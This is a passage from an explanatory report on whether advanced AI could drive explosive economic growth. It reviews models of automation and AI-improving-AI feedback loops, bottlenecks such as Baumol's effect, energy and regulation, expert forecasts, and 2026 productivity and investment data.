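| Do research | λ/β is above 1 | Not on Bloom's estimate of 0.32 |
| Both | λ/β is above the share of fixed inputs | Yes, if that share is below about 32% |

The case for explosive growth is therefore much stronger if AI can do both ordinary work and science. Even if these conditions are met, growth may not speed up soon. It takes time to build enough machines to outnumber human workers, and Davidson finds that growth in such models could take a few decades to reach 30%, even with perfect robots.

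### How likely does Davidson think this is?

In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He combined a chance of more than 30% that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time with a chance of more than one in three that this AI would cause explosive growth.

These are deliberately low bounds. His best guesses, which he gives in an appendix, refer to growth in world output per person.

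| Outcome this century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but no explosion | about 8% |
| An average between 1.5% and 5% a year | about 25% |
| An average below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. The last outcome is the closest to stagnation, but it includes growth of 1% a year, which would double average income in 70 years. He calls the exact numbers "not at all robust" and says that on another day he might put the probability of explosive growth anywhere from 15% to 60%.

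The 30% starts from a roughly 45% chance of a "virtual worker" by 2080, meaning an AI that can do anything a top professional can do remotely. He gave most weight to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's study of when enough computing power would become affordable, and less to a survey of AI researchers and the history of other technologies. If only such an AI could cause explosive growth, his figures would imply about a two-thirds chance that one developed by 2080 would do so.

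The 45% figure is the most likely to be out of date, because it depends on what people knew about AI in 2021. The two-thirds figure depends more on economics, but also on a guess about obstacles. Davidson thinks there is less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, and says he spent very little time on the question.

### AI that improves AI

A robot economy has to build its new workers, but a faster feedback loop could run on existing computers if AI systems wrote better AI software and the improved systems then wrote even better software. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

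Growth might not speed up, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback loop of AI improving AI must be for progress to accelerate without more human researchers or chips. They measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally capable AI takes half as much computing. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

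Their loop has three steps. More efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes software more efficient. For each step, they ask by what percentage the result rises when its cause rises by 1%. If the product of these three numbers is greater than 1, progress accelerates.

The same ratio, λ/β, measures how strongly software responds to research effort as in the economy-wide model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1 for software, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. That is about three times Bloom's figure for the American economy, so automating research could make progress in AI software accelerate even if it couldn't do so for technology as a whole.

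To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI systems. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return on research of 1, the loop sustains an acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

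The measured gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' productivity is only one part of research.

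At 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research productivity by nearly 50%, which is below the threshold for a sustained acceleration. But the loop could still amplify gains. If each improvement led to another 0.56 times as large, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original gain.

The comparison with the threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and estimates of that rate differ. The table shows what the same formula gives for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

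| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | Return on research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. But if research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the return on research is lower and the gain needed rises again.

The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had made researchers four times as productive, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is probably rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is good evidence that the loop was too weak on average after early 2025, but it gives little indication of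 whether the loop will remain too weak.

An acceleration could also be brief. If training an AI has two stages that each use half the computing, cutting one to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Some software improvements may also work only with more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues find that past progress has been faster for large AI systems than for small ones. If that pattern is unavoidable, better software would stop helping until companies bought more chips.

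### From better AI to faster economic growth

Rapid progress in AI research need not make the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that raise economic output. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics while remaining much less useful elsewhere. Skills could later spread between the two kinds of work, for instance if an AI built to do well on narrow tests found a way to learn new jobs from very few examples.

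The economy can also speed up AI. More useful systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and data to make the next systems more capable. This already happens on a small scale when an AI company spends its growing revenue on computing. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to their model using a general theory that Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published in April 2026. The theory shows that several loops can together cause an acceleration even if none could alone.

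Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up its own progress by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. If only one could improve, its growth would slow, because 0.6 is less than 1. If both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. Similarly, companies that learn from one another's software might together pass a threshold that none would reach alone.

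Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the combined loops but don't estimate it. They lack reliable figures for several links, including how much a more capable AI raises output. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

*GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, follows this flow of money through the world economy. Society invests part of its output in chips and AI research, which increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of work and supply more digital workers for each kind. The extra output can pay for more chips and research, so growth may accelerate.

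Several factors slow growth in the simulation, including the cost of expanding production quickly and limits on energy. Users can also add a fixed resource such as land. They choose important numbers, including how much effective compute full automation would take, so *GATE* is better for working out what a set of assumptions implies than for testing whether they are true.

Some of the model's assumptions favour fast growth. A single planner makes the investments that are best for consumers over time and, in the basic version, knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors are less certain and may invest less. The model also ignores any shortage of training data. But it assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which makes growth too slow. It allows for two extremes in the labour market, where people who lose their jobs to AI either all find other work or never work again.

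### Other ways to restore the loop

Technologies other than AI could also turn output into more workers. Davidson mentions artificial wombs, genetic engineering and whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. People could even restore the old loop without new technology by having as many children as possible.

More births could prevent growth from fading but would speed it up only slowly. If the number of researchers grew by 2.5% a year, as fast as well-fed pre-industrial populations did, Bloom's figures imply that technology would eventually improve by about 0.8% a year. Output would then grow by 3% or 4% a year, close to the recent rate. Artificial wombs could raise the number of births further, but each child would still need about twenty years to grow up and learn a job. Genetic engineering might make future researchers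 more productive, after a similar delay.

Emulations would avoid that delay, because a copy of an adult worker's brain could start work at once. In a 2016 book, Hanson describes an economy of such copies that doubles every month. In economic terms the copies would be machine workers, and how fast they made the economy grow would depend on the cost of the computers running them.

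## What could hold growth back even then?

Even if machines do most human work, the work they can't do might still limit growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to this problem. Sceptics also point to slow construction, slow experiments, regulation and customers who prefer human workers. If the sceptics are right, some of these obstacles would keep growth close to its recent rate. Others would only keep it below 30% a year, which would still allow the world economy to grow much faster than it ever has.

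### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work, such as programming and nursing, and more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple way to describe this is to let output be the harmonic mean of the two:

output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the amounts of each kind of work. If both start at 1, output is 1. If machines raise a to 10 while b stays at 1, output rises to 1.8. If they raise a to 100, output is 1.98, and even an infinite amount gives only 2. Most of the gain comes early, and after that b limits output.

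The automated work also earns a shrinking share of income, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. In this example, its share drops from 50% to 9% when a reaches 10, and to 1% when a reaches 100. Economists call this Baumol's effect, or Baumol's cost disease. Industries that improve quickly shrink as a share of the economy, so those that improve slowly increasingly determine its growth rate.

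Farming is the classic case. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Such productivity made corn so cheap that farming fell from about half of output to a couple of percent. The same seems to be happening with computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to computers rose to 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

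The size of the gain depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. That elasticity is 0.5 for the harmonic mean. If it were 1 or more, making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to show how many times larger output becomes when machines do part of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changes.

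| Share of the economy automated | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

This explains why Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagree. Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple output. Jones's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37, and Davidson used two-thirds.

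The evidence favours the lower figures. Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour run from about 0.3 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti, who use 0.3, argue that even these estimates are too high for individual tasks, because the estimates include the effect of firms shifting tasks from people to machines.

But the table also assumes that people whose work is automated don't move to other work, which makes the gains smaller. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of nine objections, Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) let workers and equipment move. In the harmonic-mean economy, b then doubles, and output quadruples instead of doubling. With 95% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.3, output grows 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Retraining takes years, so the table is a better guide to the first effects of automation than to later ones.

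### How slowly might an explosion happen?

Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move, and it lets automation speed up research. To set the model's numbers, they asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, American businesses had automated about a third of their tasks in 1950 and 81% by 2023. Machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

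Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If automation continues as before, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is nearly 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their own tasks.

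The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the change it describes hasn't happened yet. If it does happen, it will come later than the scenario's dates.

The slow scenario is close to a tipping point. In this model, the strength of the loop between automation and new ideas is a single number. Growth explodes if that number is above 1, and otherwise settles at

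long-run growth = strength × population growth / (1 − strength).

The slow scenario has a strength of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, which gives long-run growth of 19%. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that little changes this century. With a constant population, the same formula gives no long-run growth. A small error in the strength could therefore mean eventual explosive growth instead of stagnation, but either would be far off.

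The figures are also still changing. In the February 2026 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), capital productivity grew at least 5 points a year faster than other productivity. In the March version, it grew at least 3 points faster than labour productivity. Growth in the fast scenario reaches 9.6% in the March paper, but 13.0% in Charles Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The estimated productivity gap also depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap for American business as a whole falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

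### When the last tasks go

The best reply to the argument from weak links is that the human share of the work may shrink to nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating the last tasks raises output the most, as Davidson's formula also implies. In the harmonic-mean economy, if workers can move between tasks, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23%, while cutting the share left to humans from a fifth to a tenth quadruples it. Steady progress in automation would therefore produce slow growth for a long time, followed by very fast growth.

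In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of their model but expects human labour to stop being the bottleneck much sooner. The blogger predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, for at least several decades.

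Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on computers. The weak point in the forecast is the claim that this will extend to physical work, because progress in programming is poor evidence of how soon a robot could rewire a house. But the disagreement is mostly about when robots will arrive, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario once machines can do everything essential.

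Another difficulty, raised by Benjamin Jones, is that even if machines could do every task, adding more machines might not give people more of what they want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding another million of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and could make traffic worse. Faster trips would require someone to invent a better way to travel.

### Energy, land and construction

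Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and cities cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could expand about 67-fold. They compare energy use with the sunlight that reaches the Earth and conclude that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. If the economy never became more efficient, growth of 30% a year would use up the land in 16 years and the energy in 26.

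The land figure is generous because it assumes that people could build on every farm and forest, though they could also build upwards. These limits would probably allow some explosive growth before ending it. They are a much weaker objection to moderately faster growth, since an economy growing at 6% a year would take 72 years to use up the same land.

How fast people can build is a more immediate problem. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI could plausibly help to double the higher figure. But China had the advantage of being able to buy machines and copy methods that other countries had already developed. Some industries have improved almost as fast without that advantage. Total factor productivity in American computer manufacturing, for example, rose by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. However,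 a single industry can draw workers, energy and materials from the rest of the economy, while the whole world has to expand its supplies of everything.

A machine workforce funded by its own output would have to double about every 2.6 years to support growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match one worker costs about $15,000. They calculate that, at that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year even without technological progress. If the machines wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to save 40% to grow as fast.

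Their estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, and adding that to the cost of every machine worker raises the required saving rate in their formula from 20% to about 83%, even if nothing wears out. How much computing a human brain does is also very uncertain, and a high estimate makes the computing alone ten times as expensive. Chip and robot prices may fall a lot. Until they do, the cost of physical machines is a strong reason to doubt that growth could reach 30%, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could rise at all.

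### Experiments that take time

Research can have bottlenecks too. If a new medicine takes two years of analysis and eight years of trials, even instant analysis would only shorten the project from ten years to eight. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI that needs a bigger particle collider to test its physics theories and has to wait for people to build one. Charles Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

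AI systems could run many experiments at once and use simulations to rule out the least promising ones. This would mean fewer rounds of testing, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years would still take five years. Slow experiments would therefore probably delay the results of automated research, especially in medicine and heavy engineering.

The difficulty of finding new ideas could also grow faster than the number of machine researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because a growing machine workforce could raise output without better technology. They admit that growth would be harder without new inventions, since people may not want endlessly more of the same things.

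In reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson described one way output could grow a great deal before that happens. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year. If everyone did, average output per person would be about 100 times as high, and reaching that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year.

Jones answered that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which AI wouldn't obviously fix. Davidson thinks a shortage of skills is also partly to blame, and that AI could supply those skills. His example does show that people could become much richer without new inventions. But the very rich also buy things that machines can't easily make more of, such as houses in the centre of London and other people's time.

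### Laws, habits and preferences

Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions would hold growth down for several decades, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to abandon them. They compare the restrictions to English laws that banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s. England wanted to keep its industrial technology to itself, but smugglers got both workers and machinery out.

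One weakness of the comparison is that England was trying to stop foreigners from using technology they wanted, whereas a country that regulates AI may be refusing to use it itself. Benjamin Jones expects such refusals because doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions would defend their jobs, and the owners of existing equipment would try to protect its value. He adds that most people live in countries that still don't make full use of available technology.

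Davidson replies that a single region that allowed full automation would be enough for explosive growth, because others would copy it or fall behind. The arithmetic supports him. If a region with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would produce half of the world's output after about 13 years. However, the region would need enough energy, chips and raw materials, which other countries might refuse to sell. Regulation therefore seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, though the delay could be long.

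Firms might also adopt AI slowly because some tasks need far more computing power or data than others. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising ten-thousandfold at a steady rate over 80 years, which would mean growth of about 12% a year. That is four times the recent rate but well short of explosive. They think the transition is unlikely to take longer than 30 to 40 years.

Customers may insist on people for some work even when machines do it better, just as chess fans still watch human champions. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* suggests that many people would also prefer human baristas, and that parents would not entrust their children to a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for only 5% to 10% of current tasks, which would still let output grow more than a thousandfold.

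In their pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity is one third, so output rises only eightfold. Growth would average about 30% a year if that took eight years, and about 7% if it took thirty. The same calculation applies to AI that is too unreliable to work without supervision, because people would still have to supervise it.

### How much do the objections add up to?

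Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each objection is to block growth of 30% a year this century, assuming that AI can do nearly all human work.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads too slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | 10–33% |
| Official statistics fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
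| Research gets too hard | 1–10% |
| People prefer human work | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth would be "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33% to 66%. If the objections were independent, and each one's chance of success were in the middle of its range, there would be only a 24% chance that none of them succeeded. They argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, since AI good enough to get round one bottleneck would probably get round others. That is plausible, but their conclusion depends on it unless most of the objections' true chances of success are near the bottom of their ranges.

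The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is much lower, but he was answering a different question. According to Jones and Tonetti, he calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over the next decade. An estimate like this multiplies the share of work AI takes over by the cost saving on that work. For example, if AI took over 5% of an economy's work in ten years and made it 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

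*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives two reasons for such low estimates. Firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the evidence Acemoglu chose and got 0.7 points a year instead. If Acemoglu is right, AI will hardly affect growth for a decade, but his estimate has little bearing on an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

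Benjamin Jones mainly doubts that growth could reach 30%. He rejects the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. That multiple depends on the starting rate, so if ancient growth was close to zero, the same reasoning would make almost any growth rate seem possible. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed to rely less on the tenfold comparison, but replied that Jones's reasoning would also have ruled out modern growth in advance.

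Jones also objects to how long such growth would have to last. After 25 years at 30%, people would be about 700 times richer. He found a limited period of such growth, perhaps a decade, more plausible. He later told Understanding AI that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could produce "really rapid growth and higher standards of living". But Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper in which he still suggests that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automates research.

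## What do forecasts and recent measurements indicate?

If machines were beginning to replace workers throughout the economy, some statistics should change long before growth reached 30% a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus identified these statistics and examined them for the United States. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year and concluded that it was not near.

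### The signs Nordhaus looked for

In his model, people produce goods with labour, which grows slowly, and with "information capital" such as computers and software, which gets more productive every year. Output then grows according to

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement in capital's productivity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income. Suppose labour is constant, the stock of capital grows by 3% a year and its productivity improves by 10%. Output grows by 5.2% a year if α is 40%, and by 10.4% if α is 80%. Faster growth also pays for more capital, so growth keeps speeding up as α rises.

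Capital's share rises in this way only if machines substitute easily for workers, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, Baumol's effect eventually limits output growth to the growth rate of the workforce. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching acceleration. The table compares his findings, based mostly on data up to about 2015, with the latest figures. The recent figures come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated in July 2026, and from the official statistics in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

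| Sign | Nordhaus's finding | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for workers | Unclear, with an elasticity close to 1 | No regular estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | Absent, with a peak in the 1950s | Labour productivity up 2.2% a year since late 2019 (1.5% from 2007 to 2019), but no break in TFP growth |
| Capital's share of income rises | Present, at about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | 47% of business output, the highest since at least 1947 |
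| Capital grows faster than output | Absent | No longer tracked |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Present, but slow | Software and research still gaining, computing equipment back to its share of the early 2000s |
| Unmeasured gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | Absent | No regular estimate |

The last sign is a rise in output that measured inputs can't explain, in industries that use computers and software. It should appear if statisticians are missing improvements in these tools. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind.

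He also examined consumer spending. The share spent on the goods whose prices fell fastest shrank slightly, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, a very small instance of Baumol's effect.

### A rising capital share

Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share and found that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. The 2026 share of 47% is a record, but the share has risen at roughly the same rate as before. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, which hardly changes his projected date.

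Capital's share could also be rising for reasons that have little to do with automation. "Capital" here covers everything that isn't pay, including depreciation, mineral royalties and much of the income of the self-employed. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal calculation that pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and attributes the fall to weaker unions, globalisation and corporate mergers as well as technology. Labour's share began its long decline around 1970, when computers did very little of the economy's work.

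The Stanford researchers track twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. For each, they estimate the range of values that would be normal if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010. They call a reading in the top 5% of that range "strong evidence" of transformation and one in the next 15% "mild evidence". In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Overall, they saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

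Six of the twelve readings are raised, more than the two or three expected by chance. But the method counts any trend that has continued since 2010, even one that started long before modern AI. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue old trends. The researchers chose to count such trends because a lasting trend is some evidence, but this makes the label "strong" misleading.

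Another of their indicators relates more directly to the mechanism that could make growth explode. It measures the share of each dollar spent on a product that becomes income for capital anywhere along the supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human work at any stage. In electronics, where this might be expected to happen first, the share is flat or falling slightly.

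The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped Nordhaus's fourth sign because it is unclear which way it would move in an acceleration. If improving machines did all the work, each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more, so capital would shrink relative to output. Nordhaus's negative result on that sign is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

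Davidson cites a survey in which growth experts gave a mean forecast of 2.1% annual growth in output per person up to 2100. That would make the average person nearly five times richer in 75 years. The organisers didn't prompt the experts to think about AI or about growth before the modern era, so the answers may mostly reflect the steady trend of the last century.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and Open Philanthropy funded the work. Respondents gave an overall forecast of American economic growth, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

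In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. Robots can help in any home or factory, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

Overall, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2045–2049, and the median AI expert 3.0%. The two official and private forecasts the researchers found for those years were lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%. The table shows the median forecasts if AI progress is rapid, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles for the later period.

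| Group | Growth per year, 2025–2029 | Growth per year, 2045–2049 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

AI experts expect more growth than economists do, but views differ more within each group than between them. Most of the disagreement is about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less is about how soon it will arrive. That fits Coey's view that the two professions differ mainly over bottlenecks.

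In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects surprisingly low growth of 3.5% a year, some twenty years after machines have become able to do most work. The simple formula that Davidson uses gives about 10% a year once machines do nine-tenths of the work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons, which include ageing populations, trade wars, shortages of chips and power, and the decades that firms took to make good use of electricity and personal computers. Some economists also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but an observer in 1700 could have made much the same argument against modern growth. The slow spread of earlier technologies is a better reason, and the researchers had reminded everyone they surveyed that regulation and habit could delay the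 use of AI.

The survey is less informative about extreme outcomes. When Karger and colleagues combined the respondents' full ranges, they capped growth at 10% a year, although some experts had forecast much more. The AI experts' 90th percentile reached the cap, so we can't tell how likely the respondents thought 30% growth was. The sample is also small and self-selected, because only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

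Estimates from economic models differ just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite Arnon (2025), who estimates that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. They also cite the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years. Compounded, the OECD's range would raise labour productivity by 4% to 14%.

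Interest rates give some indication of how much growth investors expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates. According to the Stanford researchers, the real interest rate on ten-year American government bonds is high but not clearly outside its historical range. If investors expected explosive growth within ten years, the rate would probably be much higher.

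### Heavy investment and ordinary growth

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (The Standard, 2026). The Commerce Department had first estimated 3.4%. Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites an early estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

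AI contributed to the fast quarter mainly because companies were building things for it. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8%. Investment in computers rose at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned capital spending is 77% above its 2025 level. Much of that money is for data centres.

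Building a data centre adds to output even if the centre is never put to good use, so a construction boom is not evidence that machines have begun to drive growth. Some of the spending goes on imported chips, which count towards another country's output, and Rainey reports that data centres displaced home building. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates the total boost from AI spending at 0.4% of American output in 2025 and forecasts about the same for 2026.

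Productivity is a better guide because it should rise when firms use AI well. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since late 2019, it has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, which is a real improvement if it lasts. But AI may explain little of the difference, because the newer period began three years before ChatGPT appeared and the older one includes the 2008 financial crisis.

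Narrower measurements show a similar gap between activity and results. Writing code is only one step in producing software people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

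The AI companies' own figures are harder to check. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by its own models. Yet it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These findings count against the idea that AI research has already begun a runaway acceleration, though a feedback loop like the one Cunningham and colleagues model could still strengthen as the systems improve.

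### How soon would an acceleration show?

As in Hanson's plain sum, a new kind of growth could go unnoticed in total world output for years. Suppose that fully automated businesses produce a thousandth of world output and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 3%. After ten years, the world economy is growing by 3.3% a year, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Growth reaches 5.6% after twenty years and 17% after thirty. Baumol's effect could delay this acceleration further.

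A few years of ordinary growth should therefore change a forecast very little. Davidson's best guess is a 30% chance of explosive growth this century. If it is equally likely to begin in any year from 2021 to 2100, six years without it lower the chance to 28%, and ordinary growth through the end of 2060 lowers it to 18%. For anyone who thought explosive growth was unlikely to begin in the early years, the drop by 2026 would be even smaller.

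American growth averaged about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster than it is now. A five-year average well above that would be hard to explain as a normal boom, especially if most of the growth came from productivity. A jump of several percentage points in capital's share within a few years would break from the old trend, as would a steep rise in the share of electronics spending that goes to capital.

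The best evidence against explosive growth would be AI that meets the survey's description of rapid progress by 2030, followed by a decade or more of growth near 2.5%. Machines would then be able to do most work, yet growth would have hardly changed. If AI falls well short of that description, slow growth will be much weaker evidence, because the effect of such capable AI on growth will still be untested.

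## How different would life be?

Even with a perfect forecast of economic growth, we wouldn't know how long people would live, how they would spend their days or who would govern them. The best evidence on those questions is what changed, besides output, when people took up farming and then industry.

### What farming changed

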